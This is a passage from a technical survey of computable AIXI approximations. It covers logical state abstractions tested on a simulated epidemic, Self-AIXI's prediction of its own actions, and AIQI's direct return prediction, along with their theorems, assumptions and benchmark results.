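The most recent bits are often a poor summary of the past. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) replaces them with the answers to yes-or-no questions about the whole history. For example, the questions might be whether infections have risen recently and whether the agent has often chosen some action in the last hundred steps. The answers form an abstract state, and the context trees predict the next abstract state and reward from the current one and the agent's action. The answer to a question about something that happened a thousand steps ago still adds only one bit to the context.

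A designer can easily write more questions than the trees can handle, so the agent first selects the ones that help predict rewards. For each possible reward, it checks which combinations of answers and actions make that reward much more likely than the others, and drops questions that make no difference. It applies a lower threshold to rare rewards because these often matter most. The result can depend on the order of the questions, so the agent repeats the test on many small random sets of questions and keeps each question that usually passes.

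The main test was a simulated epidemic in a network of 1,133 people. Each person is susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered, which alone gives about 10^682 combinations. The agent sees only unreliable test results for some of the people. At each step it can vaccinate or quarantine part of the network, or do nothing. It is penalized for its actions and for every positive test, and rewarded for ending the epidemic. The designers supplied 1,489 questions.

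Yang-Zhao and colleagues report that the agent learned plausible strategies. When two doses of vaccine cut the chance of infection to a quarter, it relied almost entirely on quarantine. When two doses cut it to a twentieth, it mostly vaccinated and quarantined only at certain moments. Two older methods given the same questions didn't improve with training. When a standard method selected the questions, the agent failed to learn, so much of its success depends on the selection step.

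The agent also kept vaccinating people who had already had two doses, although further doses had no effect. None of the 1,489 questions had answers informative enough to reveal this. The approach can cover a longer history than the most recent bits do, but it loses anything the designer didn't think to ask about. Yang-Zhao and colleagues expect better questions to solve the problem.

### Self-AIXI: predicting one's own later actions

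The agents so far still search the future for good actions. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, published in 2023, propose an agent that predicts its later actions instead. Self-AIXI has two mixtures. One is AIXI's mixture ξ over environments. The other is a mixture ζ over policies, which it uses to predict itself. At each step it takes the action a that maximises

Q_ξ^ζ(h, a)

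This is the expected reward if the agent takes action a now and then behaves as ζ predicts. AIXI's formula has a maximum at every future step, while Self-AIXI's has only one, at the next action.

Each action the agent takes shifts weight in ζ toward policies that gave that action a high probability. Unlike Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI, the agent keeps these weights separate from the environments' weights, so its own actions don't count as evidence about the world.

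In the example of the two doors and the sign, a random door is worth 5, while reading the sign and then following it is worth 9. If the agent predicts that it will follow the sign with probability p and otherwise take the wrong door, reading is worth 9p, so it reads the sign if p is above 5/9. Once it has read the sign, it always takes the correct door, because that needs only one step of look-ahead. If it faces the problem many times and has read the sign before, p rises and it keeps reading the sign each time. But if p starts at 1/2, the agent never reads the sign and never finds out that it would have followed it.

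Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected shortfall from AIXI approaches zero over time. They measure the shortfall by the mixture ξ, along the histories Self-AIXI produces, and the result holds for every environment in its class. Since the agent in the sign example falls short forever, the theorem needs assumptions that rule such cases out. It makes two:

- Self-AIXI's own policy is in the class of policies that ζ mixes.
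- The agent is "sensible off-policy". On average, its future shortfall after the worst possible next action is at most slightly larger than after the action it actually takes. The ratio between the two must be less than 1/γ, where γ is the discount factor, so with γ = 0.95 the difference can be at most about 5%.

The second assumption is strong, because an agent gets no practice in situations it avoids. Catt and colleagues conjecture that it holds outside exotic cases. Kim and Lee call the assumptions unjustified and credit Wyeth with the criticism. Another theorem is that, under certain conditions, Self-AIXI learns to act optimally wherever some policy in its class can. Catt and colleagues acknowledge that they have found no interesting case in which all these conditions hold.

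They also ran an experiment, but it doesn't test an agent that looks only one step ahead. They took MC-AIXI-CTW, kept its tree search with 500 simulations per step, and changed only how the simulations continue beyond the tree. The original agent continues with random actions, while the new version uses a second set of context trees that predict its own choices. Each agent had a single run of 10,000 steps per problem, and these were the average rewards over the last 2,000:

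| Problem | Random continuation | Self-predicted continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |

Catt and colleagues count the last two problems as ties. (Their poker scores use a different scale from the 2011 scores.) In the grid, the original agent had reached 0.24 after 25,000 steps in 2011, so self-prediction seems to have sped up learning without raising the final score. Veness and colleagues had already found that a similar change helped in the cheese maze. The results support self-prediction as an aid to search, but it remains untested as a replacement for search.

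### AIQI: predicting returns directly

Self-AIXI still needs a model of the environment to calculate the reward its predicted actions would bring. Kim and Lee's AIQI, published in February 2026, doesn't use one. It uses the history and a possible next action to predict the return, which is the discounted reward over the next H steps. It then takes the action with the highest predicted return, except when it occasionally acts at random.

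AIQI makes these predictions with a mixture over return predictors, which it weights by how well they have predicted past returns. It has to round returns down to one of M levels. The agent only knows the return at step t after step t + H − 1, because the return depends on rewards up to that step. Kim and Lee therefore use N separate mixtures, where N is at least H, and each mixture learns only from the returns at every N-th step. With H = N = 4, for example, the mixture in use at step 13 has learned from the returns at steps 1, 5 and 9. The last of these depends on the rewards from steps 9 to 12, which the agent has already received.

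The return also depends on the agent's own later actions, so the theory requires each mixture to include a predictor that is correct for AIQI's own behaviour. But that behaviour itself depends on the mixtures. This is another form of the grain-of-truth problem, which Kim and Lee solve with a reflective oracle. The universal version of AIQI is therefore no more practical than AIXI.

Their main theorem says that for any ε > 0, one can set AIQI's parameters so that, with probability 1, its value eventually stays within ε of the best achievable from its current history. This holds in every environment for which the mixtures include a correct predictor. With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, the conditions in the theorem require:

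- a random action at most once in 2,000 steps on average
- at least 2,000 levels of return
- a horizon of 149 steps
- at least 226 separate mixtures

AIXI lacks this guarantee when ε is below 1/4 because it is deterministic. AIQI has it because it never stops exploring. In a repeated version of the sign problem, it would sometimes read the sign by chance, take the correct door and learn that reading leads to a high return. Kim and Lee show that Self-AIXI gets a similar guarantee if it also sometimes acts at random. This result doesn't need the assumption about being sensible off-policy, but Self-AIXI's policy class must still contain its own policy. The theorems don't specify how long the learning takes, and an agent can satisfy them even if its random actions lead it into a trap.

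AIQI does not plan, so it can choose worse actions when it learns from another agent's behaviour. Suppose each episode lasts ten steps. Choosing action 1 at every step earns a reward of 1, starting with action 1 but later choosing something else earns 0, and starting with any other action earns 0.3. AIQI watches another agent that, when it starts with action 1, keeps choosing it for the whole episode only 15% of the time. AIQI learns that starting with action 1 earns 0.15 on average, so it prefers to start with something else. That average is correct for the agent it watched, but AIQI could earn 1 by choosing action 1 throughout. An agent with a model of the environment could work this out from the same data. Kim and Lee use an example of this kind to prove that AIQI lacks a guarantee that AIXI has for learning from another policy's history.

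Kim and Lee also tested AIQI-CTW, a computable version that uses context trees to predict returns and looks back over the last 32 to 96 bits. In biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid, with eight runs each, it earned more reward than MC-AIXI-CTW for the same computing time. MC-AIXI-CTW had to simulate futures before every move, and in the grid they reduced its simulations to 40 per step to keep the running time manageable. They note that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal performance with orders of magnitude more computation.

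The choice of problems also favoured AIQI-CTW. In the 2011 experiments, the simpler planner had scored as well as tree search in the grid and in poker, and only slightly worse in rock-paper-scissors. The tests did not include Extended Tiger, where planning several steps ahead had raised the score from −0.97 to 3.97.
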